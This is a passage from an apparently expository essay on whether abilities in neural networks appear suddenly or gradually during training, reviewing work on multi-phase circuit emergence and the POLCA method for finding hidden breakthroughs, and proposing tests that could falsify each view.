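Averages can have the opposite effect, making sudden changes look gradual. Suppose a network learns 100 skills, each in a single step, at intervals of 100 steps. Its average score rises by one percentage point every 100 steps. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the plotted scores form a straight line.

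*In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reports internal changes in a network that were not visible in its accuracy. Each prompt contained four labelled items and a fifth for the network to label. The correct labels depended on which of three tasks the prompt came from, so the network had to infer the task.

With one attention head per layer, accuracy stalled at 30–40% while the network did not use the examples, stalled again at about 75% while it attended only to their labels, and reached 100% once it paired each item with its label. At the transitions between stages, accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly because different heads could develop different circuits in parallel, but attention patterns still changed markedly, including around step 30,000.

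Their theory also shows why the same internal change may be obvious in one dataset and almost invisible in another. In a simplified version with two tasks, a network that ignores the examples gets 50% right. Attending to the labels should raise accuracy to 79% when there are 8 classes of item, but only to 56% when there are 32.

The hidden changes may look sharper than they are. Attention weights come from a softmax, which responds most strongly to changes in the scores when those scores are close together. When a head attends to two tokens, moving the difference in their scores from −2 to 2 raises the attention on one of them from 12% to 88%. Minegishi and colleagues could address this by plotting the scores before the softmax as well as the attention weights.

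Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes without choosing a skill in advance. Their method, POLCA, divides the change in loss on each example among directions in weight space. The share for a direction b is approximately

(b · ∇L) × (b · Δθ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that example and Δθ is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. They add a correction for curvature, take the directions from the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian at successive checkpoints, and group examples whose losses change in similar ways along the same direction.

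In a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the cases that required carrying. The best group found from those curves contained 51% carries, compared with 97% for POLCA's best group. POLCA also classified 35.5% of its groups as having hidden breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none for the ordinary curves. In a model trained on Wikipedia, it found groups such as predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

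The groups are good evidence that a smooth average can hide distinct skills, but the evidence that those skills arrive suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough in much the same way as Chen and colleagues, so their method also assigns a date to a gradual curve. When applied to a falling loss, the printed formula finds the end of a drop instead of its start, so a drop that started before step 1,000 could count as a later one.

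A drop in loss along one direction may also leave the network's abilities unchanged. If movement along one direction lowers the loss on an example by 0.3 and movement along another raises it by 0.3, the prediction is no better. Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that the sharpest directions often reflect oscillation, and they remove directions along which the average loss rises. A stronger test would be to reverse the movement along a direction and check whether the associated skill disappears.

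### What would prove each side wrong

If "sudden" and "gradual" are loosely defined, no result can rule out either view. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so frequent enough measurements will usually reveal intermediate states. When a curve is smooth, anyone can propose that dividing the measured quantity more finely would reveal jumps. Researchers therefore need to fix the time scale and the unit of measurement before they look.

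For example, they could call a change sudden if a circuit's effect on the log probability of the right answer goes from 10% to 90% of its final value within 1% of training. Most of Pythia's published checkpoints are too far apart for this test, so it would need new runs with more frequent checkpoints and a separate curve for each run.

The case for gradual emergence would fail if most semantic-role circuits met this criterion, especially if they also passed the test with one preposition and several roles. Smooth changes in attribution concentration would then be irrelevant. The case for sudden emergence would fail if most circuits took a large share of training to develop even on individual examples, or if the apparent jumps became more gradual whenever warm-up was longer.

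The idea of hidden jumps should be tested separately. It would fail if the loss on individual examples, along directions chosen in advance, changed as gradually as the average loss. The case for it would also be much weaker if random directions produced equally sharp drops and equally meaningful groups.
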